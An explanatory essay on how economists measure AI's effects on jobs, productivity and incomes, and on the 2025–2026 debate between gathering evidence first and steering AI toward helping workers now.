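# Measuring advanced AI and its economic effects: data, institutions and the dispute over forecasts

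## How economies are measured and what advanced AI adds to the task

Governments measure economies with surveys and with records that people and firms have to file anyway, such as tax returns. Statistical agencies use these to calculate official statistics, including employment, unemployment, wages, prices and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a given period. The agencies keep to set methods and a set calendar, so that a figure for this March measures roughly the same thing as a figure for March ten years ago. This consistency also means that the categories are old. The unemployment rate, for example, gives the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for it, but it doesn't distinguish a worker who lost a job to software from one whose employer lost a big customer.

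Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that omission more serious. Economists disagree about whether and when AI will become transformative, meaning able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did (the exact threshold varies by author). Many of them nevertheless want the same data. In September 2025, some forty economists and policy experts, including two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, asked the US Labor Secretary for better and faster labour statistics. In their *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, they begin by acknowledging that they disagree about how AI will affect labour markets and how government should respond.

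### From what AI can do to who gains

A company that employs 200 people to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds might buy an AI agent, a program that reads a customer's message, looks up the order and either replies or drafts a reply for an employee. Several steps lie between the program's abilities and any effect on the national economy, and the effect can stall at each of them.

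Capability is what an AI system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Here the vendor might run the agent on a few thousand old queries and report the share it resolves correctly. Such a test is quick and cheap to repeat with every new model, and it involves none of the company's staff or customers.

Adoption means actual use, and signing a contract is a weak form of it. In early 2024 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 recently hired support agents on its shopping site Taobao. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that 17.9% of the agents with access never used the tool during the four-week trial, while 6.2% used it in every chat. Asking Alibaba whether it used AI would not have revealed this variation. A business survey can record the purchase, but measuring how much workers use a tool requires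 more detailed data, such as the software's own logs.

AI can also change the tasks within a job. An AI agent may take over simple questions, such as where a parcel is, and leave disputes about damaged goods to people, or people may keep all of the work and do it faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied the second case in *Generative AI at Work*, using data on 5,172 customer support workers at a large software firm that introduced a chat assistant in stages. Some of the workers had the assistant and some did not. Access raised the number of issues a worker resolved per hour by 15% on average, with a gain of about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers and close to nothing for the most experienced. The researchers could measure this only because the firm gave them access to its internal records. For economists without such access, the nearest substitute is a catalogue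 of the tasks in each occupation. They use it to score an occupation's exposure, which is how far AI could do those tasks or is already doing them.

The effects on employment, wages and output are much less certain than the gain in productivity. If the 200 people became 15% faster and the number of queries stayed the same, 174 could do the work (200 divided by 1.15). The company could dismiss the other 26. It could instead stop replacing people who leave, in which case the loss would fall on applicants it never hires. Or it could open the desk at weekends and keep everyone. Economists say that AI substitutes for workers when it replaces their labour and complements them when it raises the value of that labour, and a 15% gain in speed is compatible with either. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors acknowledge that their data do not cover wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the skills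 of the people it hired. Measuring these effects requires data on jobs, pay and sales from other firms as well, because a company that keeps its own staff may end its contract with an outside call centre.

Output is also hard to measure. At Alibaba, customer service chats got shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change. Whether the service desk produced more depends on which of these figures counts as its output. A quicker answer that the customer gets for free may also never appear in any company's sales.

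Finally, the saving can go to shareholders as profit, to customers as lower prices, to the remaining staff as pay, or to the AI vendor as fees. The split depends a good deal on competition. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that sellers in competitive markets pass cost savings on to buyers, but that strong competition cannot be taken for granted in many of the markets that could benefit from AI. Tracing the split requires company accounts, price data and wages by type of worker, none of which a count of jobs includes.

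So nobody can read job losses off a test score, or a productivity boom off the number of firms with an AI subscription.

### Where the numbers come from

Suppose one of the 200 is 24 years old and also works weekend shifts in a shop. A household survey, in which interviewers question people about themselves, would record one employed person, with an age, a level of schooling and an occupation. An employer survey would record two jobs in two industries, but not the person's age. Household surveys also cover the self-employed, farm workers and people without a job, all of whom the US payroll survey leaves out.

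The payroll survey of employers measures total employment more precisely than the household survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, total employment has to change by about 600,000 in a month before the household survey can distinguish the change from sampling error, compared with about 136,000 for the payroll survey. If AI eliminated 100,000 support jobs nationwide in one month and nothing else changed, the loss would be too small to distinguish from sampling error in either survey's total.

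The American Economic Association's summary also describes a worse problem for the study of AI. Household surveys contain little about a person's employer, and business surveys generally contain little about occupations. One survey may therefore show that a young customer-service worker has lost her job, and another that her former employer has bought an AI agent, but researchers cannot connect the two unless an agency links the underlying records.

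Administrative records are by-products of running a government. Nearly all US employers have to file unemployment-insurance tax records, which come close to a full count and so have little sampling error. Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses them to correct its payroll survey, replacing the survey's estimate for March with the count from the tax files. However, the records are slow to arrive, omit off-the-books work, and contain only what the tax system requires, which does not include whether an employer uses AI.

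Private data are records that companies hold, such as payrolls, job postings and logs of AI use. They can be very detailed and available almost immediately. A payroll processor could follow each of the 200 support workers from one payday to the next. But these records overrepresent larger, more digitised businesses and middle- and high-skill jobs, and the companies that own them decide who can see them. The economists at the American Economic Association's session worried that this could bias published research. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely share their data, while firms with better results often do, the research will understate displacement, which is the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does work that people did.

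Good surveys on the same subject can produce very different numbers because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three figures for late 2025: 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that used AI. All three can be right. The employer of the 200 support workers would count once in the first figure, however many of them used the new tool, while all 200 workers would count in the third.

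Five American sources come up again and again in arguments about AI and the economy:

- The Current Population Survey is the monthly survey of about 60,000 households behind the unemployment rate.
- The payroll survey, officially the Current Employment Statistics survey, is a monthly count of jobs, hours and earnings at about 121,000 businesses and government agencies.
- The Annual Business Survey is a large yearly Census Bureau survey of employers, with questions on technology that change from one year to the next.
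- The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a voluntary survey that goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, as the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains, and includes questions on AI.
- O*NET is a free database, under Labor Department sponsorship, that describes 923 occupations and contains more than 19,000 statements of the tasks people do in them.

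Unlike the other four, O*NET describes what an occupation involves. It draws on reports from people in the job, expert and analyst ratings, job postings and, more recently, machine learning. It does not count workers, so to estimate how many people have exposed jobs, a researcher has to join its task descriptions to employment figures from elsewhere.

The two business surveys also suit different purposes. Results from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey come out about a month after collection ends, soon enough to follow the spread of a new tool. However, only around one business in ten answered the survey's latest set of extra AI questions, according to a presentation at the National Academies. The Annual Business Survey usually takes a year or more to produce finished data, but it gives researchers more detail, and inside secure government data centres they can match a firm's answers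 to its history in other official records.

### Cause and comparison groups

Companies that use AI tend to be bigger and to grow faster than companies that don't, but that matching has already shown that AI may not be the cause. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) joined firms' answers about AI, robots and other technologies in the 2019 Annual Business Survey to employment records for the same firms' establishments going back to 1978. The adopters had been larger and faster-growing for decades before the technologies spread. Establishments of firms that adopted robots outgrew the rest by 0.8% a year between 1978 and 1998, but by only 0.4% a year between 1999 and 2018, when robot use was rising. A researcher with only the recent data would credit robots with a growth advantage that adopters already had.

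The opposite error is also possible. A company in trouble may buy an AI agent to cut costs, and observers then blame the agent for job losses that would have happened anyway.

Asking managers does not solve this problem. The Census Bureau (2025) reported that, in data for 2022, businesses adopting technologies such as AI and robotics most often said their number of workers had not changed as a result. But a manager who gives this answer is estimating how many people the firm would have employed without the technology, a number nobody has observed.

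A comparison group is a way to estimate it. It consists of people or firms that resemble the users of AI but do not have it, and their experience stands in for what would have happened to the users otherwise. In the simplest version:

effect of AI = (change among those with AI) − (change among those without it)

The Alibaba trial shows how much it can matter to subtract the change that would have happened without the tool. Among agents with the assistant, the average chat shortened by 5%, from 534 seconds in the four weeks before the trial to 508 seconds during it. A company that compared only these two figures would credit the tool with the whole 5%. But Alibaba had chosen at random which agents got the tool, and when Ni and colleagues compared the two groups, they put the effect of access at 1.1%. The two percentages are averaged slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain such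 a wide gap. Most of the improvement would apparently have happened anyway. The agents were new and presumably getting quicker with practice, and the trial ran across the Lunar New Year, when the mix of queries may well have been unusual.

Access to the assistant also had a smaller effect than use of it, because agents took up its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The researchers estimate that access shortened chats by 1.1%, while use shortened them by 4.1%. An executive deciding whether to buy the software needs the first figure, at least until more of the staff use it, while someone asking what the technology does when people use it needs the second.

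Random assignment is the cleanest way to form a comparison group because, with enough people, the two groups differ only in whether they have the tool. Most firms don't assign software randomly. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents without the AI assistant served as the comparison group for those who had it. This works as long as the two groups' performance would otherwise have followed the same trend.

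Comparisons of this kind are harder to make over longer periods and across whole economies. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, so the trial cannot show how a year of use affects hiring. The same problem develops more slowly across an economy. Once nearly every firm uses AI, the few that do not are unusual and make a poor comparison group. Firms also affect one another. If a company with an AI agent takes customers from a rival without one, its staff may grow while the rival's shrinks. Comparing the two will then make AI appear to increase employment, even if the industry as a whole employs fewer people.

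### What to do in the meantime

Evidence of this quality takes time to gather, and governments have to choose a policy, or choose to have none, in the meantime. Three positions dominate the argument. The first is to improve the data first so that they can guide policy, as the September 2025 letter emphasizes. The second is to steer AI now. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that markets left alone may invest too little in AI that helps workers, and they consider changes to tax, antitrust and other policies to correct this. The third is to wait and deal with problems as they appear. The economist John Cochrane argued for this in remarks included in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), on the grounds that governments know too little to steer a technology in advance.

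People do not fit neatly into these groups. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson all signed the letter asking for data. So did Erik Brynjolfsson, who then helped to organise a statement in July 2026 whose signers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), want both deeper research and new policies and institutions. Andrew McAfee of MIT refused to sign that statement and published his own version in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He kept the demand to understand the economics of transformative AI but replaced the language about steering the technology with a call for the ability to respond quickly.

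## The case for gathering evidence before choosing policies

Economists disagree even about whether AI will add or remove jobs. When The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026, eight predicted no net change, five predicted losses and three predicted gains, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. A government that based its programme on one group's prediction could easily prepare for the wrong problem.

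Economists also dispute the measures that such a programme would have to use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, had compared five measures of exposure to AI. Two use records of what people do with AI assistants, one uses experts' judgements of which skills AI could replace, one uses ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and one uses mentions of AI skills in job postings. The measures differ most for the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. A legislature might, for example, offer wage insurance to everyone in a highly exposed occupation, topping up their pay if they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. A tax preparer might then qualify under one measure but not another.

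### The letter to the Labor Secretary

Forty-two people signed the letter sent to Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer on 9 September 2025. Four are Nobel laureates in economics: Daron Acemoglu, Ben Bernanke, Simon Johnson and Joseph Stiglitz. Two, Bernanke and Janet Yellen, are former chairs of the Federal Reserve. Stiglitz is a prominent critic of free-market economics, but the signatories also include Michael Strain and Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

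The signers have different views on AI and the role of government, but they all want AI to strengthen American workers and leave none of them behind, and they agree that nobody can pursue that goal properly without better data. They give two reasons in the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published.

One reason to gather evidence first is to detect AI's economic effects quickly. If AI unexpectedly creates a surge in demand for health-care workers who can use it, governments and employers could adjust their training programmes to fill the new jobs. If it instead causes massive job losses among retail workers over fifty, policymakers would know to modernise the safety net for those workers. A government that had already put its money into training courses would be well prepared for the surge in health-care jobs but badly prepared for the retail job losses.

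The signers want the data to be detailed as well as fast. If both of their examples happened in the same quarter, with shops laying off 50,000 people over fifty while hospitals and clinics hired 50,000 younger people with AI skills, total employment wouldn't change. Only figures by age and industry would show that one group needs help and another is in demand. So the signers ask for improvements to particular Labor Department datasets, including a larger household survey.

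This argument has a gap, because the signers stipulate in the retail example that AI caused the job losses. Real data would show older shop workers losing their jobs, but online shopping or weak consumer spending might explain the losses just as well. How much this matters depends on the policy. An unemployed 58-year-old needs an income whatever the cause, so fast figures may be enough to justify extending benefits, but not a tax on automation, which makes sense only if automation is responsible. The more a policy targets AI itself, the more it needs evidence with a comparison group, which takes longer to produce.

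The other reason is scenario planning, which does not require anyone to know what AI will do. Planners assume an event and work out who would be affected and how. The signers' example is a rapid advance in the combination of AI and robots over the next several years. Analysts could estimate what would happen to manufacturing workers by region, income and education. Policymakers could then decide in advance what they might do, and avoid "policymaking on the fly in an economic crisis".

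Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, posed a similar exercise in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a set of slides from April 2025. He asked what people would need to understand better, and what their organisations should do now, if they knew that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two to three years. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Sceptics can do the exercise too, because it assumes that AGI is coming and doesn't require them to forecast it.

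Detailed data make such exercises better. To plan for a wave of factory automation, a state government needs to know how many people work in its factories, what they earn and which other local employers might hire them. But officials cannot learn from those data how likely the wave is. They still have to decide how much to spend preparing for something that may never happen, and the signers' differences over the role of government would probably resurface over that question.

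Scenario planning also shows that calling for evidence is different from calling for delay. It produces plans before the event, and a government might want to carry out some of them at once. The signers say that data will inform policy, and their examples always run from a finding to a response, but they never ask the government to wait for the data before acting. A person can sign such a letter and still want a new tax or subsidy immediately, so Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor, who favour steering AI now, did not contradict themselves by signing it.

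### The July 2026 statement

Ten months later a much larger group made a broader appeal. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Korinek, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, organised "We Must Act Now" and released it on 13 July 2026. It runs to only 88 words, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*, and contains three points:

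- AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a much shorter period. Many people could lose their jobs, and living standards could rise a great deal.
- Economists, policymakers and the people who lead technology companies "must act now to understand the economics of transformative AI". They must also build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" with which to steer AI, so that it complements people and society gains from it.

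The first two points are worded with "may" and "could", and the third with "must". Someone who thinks an economic transformation is possible but unlikely can therefore sign, as long as they consider the possibility serious enough to prepare for. This helps explain how the organisers recruited Acemoglu, who still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its enthusiasts expect.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first. The organisers counted 16 Nobel laureates among them, although Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026) put the number at 15. Within days the total was approaching 2,000. By then, Axios reported, the signers included Paul Krugman on the political left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary. Axios attributed this breadth to the organisers keeping the text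 "tight and vague". The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many economists take the possibility seriously, but not that they agree on what to do.

Some of the signers work for AI companies, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, notes that Korinek is on leave from his university to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic. These people know the technology well, and some of them can see data that outsiders can't. Their employers also have a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be very powerful, and in how governments regulate it.

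The signers' explanations are more specific than the text they signed. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Agrawal said AI could raise living standards around the world or concentrate wealth severely, depending on how people redesign their political and economic systems today.

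Brynjolfsson said that AI's capabilities are advancing far faster than economists' understanding of the consequences, and that people should guide AI to complement humans instead of imitating them. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, saw uncertainty about the size and timing of the effects as a reason for a broad effort to steer the technology. Acemoglu wanted to redirect AI to benefit workers. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that societies should make collective, democratic choices about AI because relying on the market risks leaving most citizens behind.

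Of the six people in Stanford's announcement, only Cunningham talked purely about understanding what is happening. He said, "We are driving in the fog", and called for a coordinated effort to bring clarity to a confusing situation.

### Whether the statement asks for evidence or for policy

Some journalists focused on the uncertainty the statement described. Lichtenberg wrote in Fortune that it was "not a policy platform" but "a demand for the infrastructure to see clearly". The Next Web called it a confession and suggested that the fight over who captures the gains could wait until economists understood what was happening. Reuters, however, reported that the signers wanted governments and technology leaders to create policies and institutions urgently. Buie-Moltz, writing for Korinek's business school, described the statement as a call for research and preparation.

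The text only partly supports the first of these readings. It names no tax, law, agency or sum of money, so Lichtenberg is right that it isn't a platform. But it doesn't mention data, statistics or measurement either. Its only reference to evidence is the word "understand", which is joined to "build" only by "and", so the sentence doesn't say that understanding should come first.

The statement also commits its signers to a particular direction for the technology, AI that complements people. An economist who wanted to see the evidence before taking a position on direction would have trouble signing it. But the statement does not require government to do the steering. Technology leaders are among the people who "must act now", and a company could change its own incentives without a new law.

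The signers' explanations support the same conclusion. Of the six people in the Stanford announcement, all but Cunningham spoke of guiding or redirecting AI, or of preparing institutions for it. Lichtenberg attributed the remark about fog to Korinek, which makes the evidence-only reading look stronger than it is. In the announcement, Korinek actually warned against waiting for certainty.

Critics thought the statement was about policy. The economist David Henderson accepted its first two points but objected to the word "steer", which sounded to him like government control. The economics writer Noah Smith said in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026) that he wanted to know exactly what actions it was calling for. Andrew McAfee made a complaint similar to Henderson's in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He described the edits in his own version as "textually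 minor", but he found "more than a whiff of dirigisme", or state direction of the economy, in the closing words about steering AI.

The evidence reading has some merit as a description of the organisers' priorities. Platformer reported that Brynjolfsson told The New York Times that better data was among his highest priorities. A month before the statement, his lab had launched a public platform, the AI Economic Indicators. According to *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform* (Chowdhry, 2026), it tracks labour markets, productivity, adoption and the value that AI creates. With ADP Research, the research arm of a large payroll company, the lab also runs a dashboard that follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations.

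More research followed the statement. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and his co-authors revised their study of young workers' jobs using a larger dataset. In September the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, published a page for *The Economics of Transformative AI*, its volume of sixteen studies on subjects from innovation to human purpose.

The statement calls for evidence and policy together but doesn't specify which policies. People who think evidence should come first can find support in the organisers' research, but they can't claim that all the signers agree with them.

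### What the organisers want to find out

Before the statement, the organisers had already made their clearest argument for putting research ahead of remedies. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), argues that economists have to define the basic questions before they can find effective solutions. It ends with a long list of policy areas, including tax, labour law, education, social insurance and antitrust, and presents them as matters that will arise as the research progresses. Its proposed next steps are things like working groups and institutional support for research.

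The three economists were just as clear that the research could not wait for the technology to mature. They expected the social changes to come slowly at first and then suddenly, so waiting until the changes were obvious would leave too little time to start studying them. The 2026 statement calls for the same urgency in building institutions as well as in research.

The finished version of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) came out in the same month as the letter to the Labor Secretary. According to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper defines AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. If it had averaged 1% a year,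 the threshold would be between 3% and 5%. Productivity doubles in about 70 years at 1% annual growth and in about 14 years at 5%.

This definition is demanding, but others are more so. The 2024 draft mentions a proposal to reserve the term for annual output growth of at least 30%. Two economists could therefore agree on every fact about an economy whose productivity is growing at 4% a year and still disagree about whether AI had transformed it. The 2025 definition also depends on an outcome, so nobody can apply it by testing an AI system. Applying it requires several years of productivity statistics, because a single good year might just be a recovery from a recession.

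The agenda sorts its questions into nine "Grand Challenges". Measurement would help much more with some of them than with others.

| Challenge | One of its questions | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | How can economists detect early signs of an AI-driven growth explosion? | Output, investment and productivity figures |
| Innovation | Where will AI automate scientific discovery, and what will hold it back? | The cost, number and quality of discoveries |
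| Income distribution | Will AI displace most workers, or will demand for labour rise in some areas? | Jobs and pay by occupation |
| Decision-making and power | Will one AI system dominate, or a few, or many? | Market shares and prices |
| Geoeconomics | How will AI change the balance of power among states? | Trade data, though much of this is strategic judgement |
| Information | How will AI affect the quality of the information people receive? | Tests of accuracy, once researchers agree on a standard |
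| Safety | How do the costs of making AI safe compare with the benefits? | Spending on safety; the harm it prevents is hard to observe |
| Well-being | Should work keep its present importance if machines can do nearly all of it? | Surveys of life satisfaction, which cannot settle what people ought to value |
| Transition | Which policies would reduce the costs of adjustment? | Trials of those policies |

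The question about a growth explosion is the one that most directly concerns measurement, and the 2024 draft describes how researchers might approach it. Its model is a study by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for signs that computing was replacing labour well enough to make growth accelerate sharply. Part of the answer depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution:

elasticity = (% rise in the use of capital relative to labour) ÷ (% fall in the price of capital relative to labour)

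Here capital includes computers and software. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 20% more of it per worker, the elasticity is 2, and spending on computing rises 8% relative to spending on wages (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If firms use only 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and relative spending falls 5.5% (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945). When the elasticity stays above 1, capital takes a growing share of national income as it gets cheaper. The economy also depends less on the limited supply of workers, which is why growth can speed up in these models.

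A rising capital share is therefore one sign to look for. Nordhaus largely did not find the signs he looked for, but his study dates from 2021 and relied mainly on figures for the whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal cite Besiroglu and colleagues, who found that capital's share was rising within AI research. A change in such a small industry could easily be invisible in national figures, even though faster AI research might set off the wider changes.

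For this reason the draft proposes a regularly updated dashboard of many indicators, sorted into seven groups. Six of the groups cover the inputs to AI (such as computing power and energy), AI's capabilities, economic output, changes within industries, the distribution of income, and comparisons between countries. The seventh covers financial prices, which might move before the other indicators do. For example, if people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and this tends to push interest rates up. But financial prices reflect what investors believe, and investors have no more experience of transformative AI than anyone else.

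The same lack of precedent limits the whole programme. The draft acknowledges that AI may be such a radical break with the past that relevant historical data are scarce, so it gives economic theory a large role. It also suggests simulating economies with thousands or even millions of AI agents in place of people to compare policies quickly. This would be a more elaborate form of the scenario planning in the September 2025 letter. But a simulation's reliability would depend on how well the agents imitated human behaviour, and researchers would still have to check it against real workers and firms.

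Some of the evidence the organisers want will not exist until someone tries a policy. Under the heading of transition, the 2025 agenda includes the question of how retraining subsidies, grants for reorganising firms and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules, could reduce adjustment costs. More detailed employment statistics would show which workers might need retraining, but to learn whether a subsidy gets those workers back into work, a government has to offer it to some and not to a comparison group.

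## The case for steering AI towards helping workers now

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want better data, and also policies that change what AI companies build and what employers buy. They think AI can either replace people's skills or make those skills more valuable, that people choose which it does, and that present incentives favour replacement.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the choice with three imagined AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median US pay is $79,000. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for certified mechanics, and the job's pay would fall even if they hired more people. The second suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. It lets mechanics take on harder problems, though it also helps novices compete with veterans.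 The third trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

The three economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise pays well when somebody needs it and few people have it. US air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

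They sort technologies into five classes by how each affects the value of expertise and the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

| Class | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A faster electric cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
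| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on oxygen sensor lets a technician do what once took a blood test | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Up | Up |

In their view, only the last class is unambiguously pro-worker. They use it to explain why two centuries of automation have not pushed the labour share towards zero. The US labour share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and more than 60% of American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the labour share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, a decline they link to automation. Much of the new work since 1980 has been in professional and managerial jobs, and displaced factory and office workers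 often lacked the education to enter them.

The economist Joshua Gans objected to their treatment of expertise-levelling. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he argued that a tool that gives more people a skill does what a school does, and that nobody thinks universal literacy was bad for workers because it ended the advantage of the few who could already read. This is a fair criticism of the definition. The customer-support assistant that helped novices most and veterans hardly at all would probably count as expertise-levelling, so a government that backed only unambiguously pro-worker AI might overlook tools that help lower-paid people a lot.

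### Why companies might choose replacement

Acemoglu and his co-authors give several reasons why companies might not choose to help workers without encouragement, even when doing so would raise productivity. One concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on them. Suppose a factory creates $10 million of value a year, of which skilled workers receive $6 million and the owners $4 million. A machine that makes those workers replaceable might reduce the total to $9.7 million but cut the wage bill to $5.2 million. The owners would gain $500,000 a year even though the factory would be less productive.

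The US tax code adds to the incentive to automate, because it taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to do their work. AI developers also favour automation because the leading firms already know how to sell automation software to businesses, and start-ups tend to build what those firms might buy. The three economists also blame the field's devotion to AGI, which they describe as an ideology.

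Acemoglu and colleagues have much less evidence that AI investment is going the wrong way. They acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes and their own informal assessment. They also acknowledge that pro-worker tools may be less profitable or harder to build. Their confidence varies between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the Hamilton Project version, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, while in the NBER version they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

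Gans wanted them to identify what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels. The tax code and the factory example seem to meet that request, since in both cases an employer can profit from automation that brings society little or nothing. But neither comes with an estimate of how far it shifts investment in AI.

### Nine policies

The paper contains nine policy ideas. Four would support particular kinds of AI by using public spending on health care and education to favour tools that assist staff, building AI expertise inside government, funding research on how people and AI work together, and offering prizes. The other five would change the conditions under which companies make choices about AI: equal tax treatment of labour and software, stronger antitrust enforcement, a voice for workers in how employers use AI, legal protection for the expertise that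 companies use to train AI, and looser occupational licensing, so that a nurse with a good AI tool could do more of a doctor's work.

Governments have a lot of influence as buyers. Public insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the US spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. As a precedent, the share of hospitals using electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade after a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to promote them. But officials can easily check whether a hospital has electronic records, and would find it much harder to tell whether its AI makes nurses' expertise more valuable.

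### Why Acemoglu signed the July statement

Acemoglu would not sign the first draft of "We Must Act Now". In a post that Noah Smith quoted, Acemoglu said that he helped revise the text after the organisers approached him, and that he wholeheartedly agreed with its closing call to steer AI so that it complements people. Smith guessed that Acemoglu had the words about steering added. That is plausible, but Acemoglu did not say which words he changed.

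Acemoglu wrote on X that pursuing AGI amounts to a plan to take meaningful work away from people, and that steering AI must therefore be "a first priority", Axios reported. A month later he said he was very worried that things would not work out "if we don't change things now" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). He was pleased that Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects much larger productivity gains from AI than he does, increasingly wants to redirect it too. Their agreement suggests that the case for steering AI doesn't depend on expecting small productivity gains.

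### Smith's objection

Smith, who also found the statement too vague to sign, thinks steering is "basically impossible". He argued that inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions, and that the more general the technology, the less they know. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, so he could not have known whether his engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that human radiologists would be obsolete within a few years. Smith wrote that their hiring and salaries instead boomed because AI complemented their skills, though he gave no figures.

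An example shows why such forecasts go wrong. Suppose AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 30%. Hospitals then need fewer radiologists if the number of scans stays the same, but more if the number rises by over 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). A developer can measure the time saved in a trial, but the number of scans depends on doctors, patients and insurers.

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy, not the tool. Cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, but they also increased demand for branches, which helped teller employment. The iPhone was not designed to imitate tellers, but mobile banking reduced the need for branches and therefore for tellers.

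Smith also asks who would do the steering, a question he had raised in early 2024 in the *Book review* of *Power and Progress* on his blog, Noahpinion. In that 2023 book, Acemoglu and Johnson suggest subsidies for technologies that raise the labour share. Nobody can observe a technology's effect on the labour share before the technology exists, so Smith expected the decisions to fall to "some sort of mandarins in a room somewhere". He thought such a panel would reward and punish inventors more or less at random, and slow American companies down while their Chinese rivals carried on. He also found no case in the book of a government or union getting a company to choose a different technology for the sake of workers.

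Smith also doubted that economists would guess better than engineers. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had found that industrial robots reduced jobs and wages, but Smith listed six later studies that mostly associated robots or other advanced technology with higher employment. These studies are weaker evidence against Acemoglu than they appear, because four of them looked at individual companies or nursing homes, which may have grown at their rivals' expense. The original study compared local labour markets, not companies as Smith said. However, the other two later studies also looked at local labour markets and still found generally positive effects, so the evidence does conflict.

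### The reply

Acemoglu gave his best answer in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on the day Smith published his objection (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*, 2026). Cowen asked whether a regulator would have to inspect and approve each company's use of AI. Acemoglu said he had never argued for that and did not believe in it. He wants to start by changing the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy in "a supporting role".

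This removes the mandarins, but it also makes steering sound rather weak. If companies automate because it is profitable, as he and his co-authors argue, changing aspirations will achieve little unless the incentives change too.

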